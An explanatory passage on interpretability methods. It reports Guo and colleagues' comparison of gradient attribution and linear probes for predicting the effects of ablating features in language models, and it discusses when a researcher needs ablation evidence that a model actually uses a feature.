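Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and a Llama model, with tasks such as naming a country's capital. They removed single features and recorded whether the correct answer became more or less likely. For comparison, they fitted a linear probe that predicts the output from how far the state at the last token points in a feature's direction. They then used the probe's slope to predict the effect of removing the feature.

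| Model | Gradient gets the sign right | Probe gets the sign right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 97% | 35% |

Reversing the probe's predictions would not necessarily work, even though its figures are below the 50% that a coin toss would give. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero effect for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of these zero predictions but still overstated the effects overall.

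A feature that ranks higher in a statistical search can have less effect on the model's output than one that ranks lower. In one example, picked afterwards as an illustration, the larger Gemma model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, although that removal changed the model's state only a quarter as much.

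The attribution approximates the effect of small changes. It stayed close to the measured effect when Guo and colleagues pushed the state slightly along a feature's direction, and it nearly always had the right sign when the push was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, it was badly wrong for most features. A researcher who plans large pushes has to measure their effect directly. The attribution also doesn't show that a feature is necessary for a behaviour or is its only cause.

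### When the researcher needs to show use

Guo and colleagues still recommend activation statistics for finding candidate features, and for some purposes those statistics are enough. A researcher who wants to sort incoming messages by urgency needs a feature with high sensitivity and few false firings on real messages. She doesn't need the model's reply to depend on that feature, or the feature to work better than one from an untrained model. A failed ablation test wouldn't count against her claim, which is only about which prompts make the feature fire.

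A researcher needs evidence that the model uses the feature if she says that the feature explains why the model hurries its replies, or if she plans to remove it to stop that. Khera's e-values, which come from ablations, test this kind of claim. The test should use new prompts, as a test of activations should, and the researcher should choose the output measure, intervention size and matched controls before she runs it.
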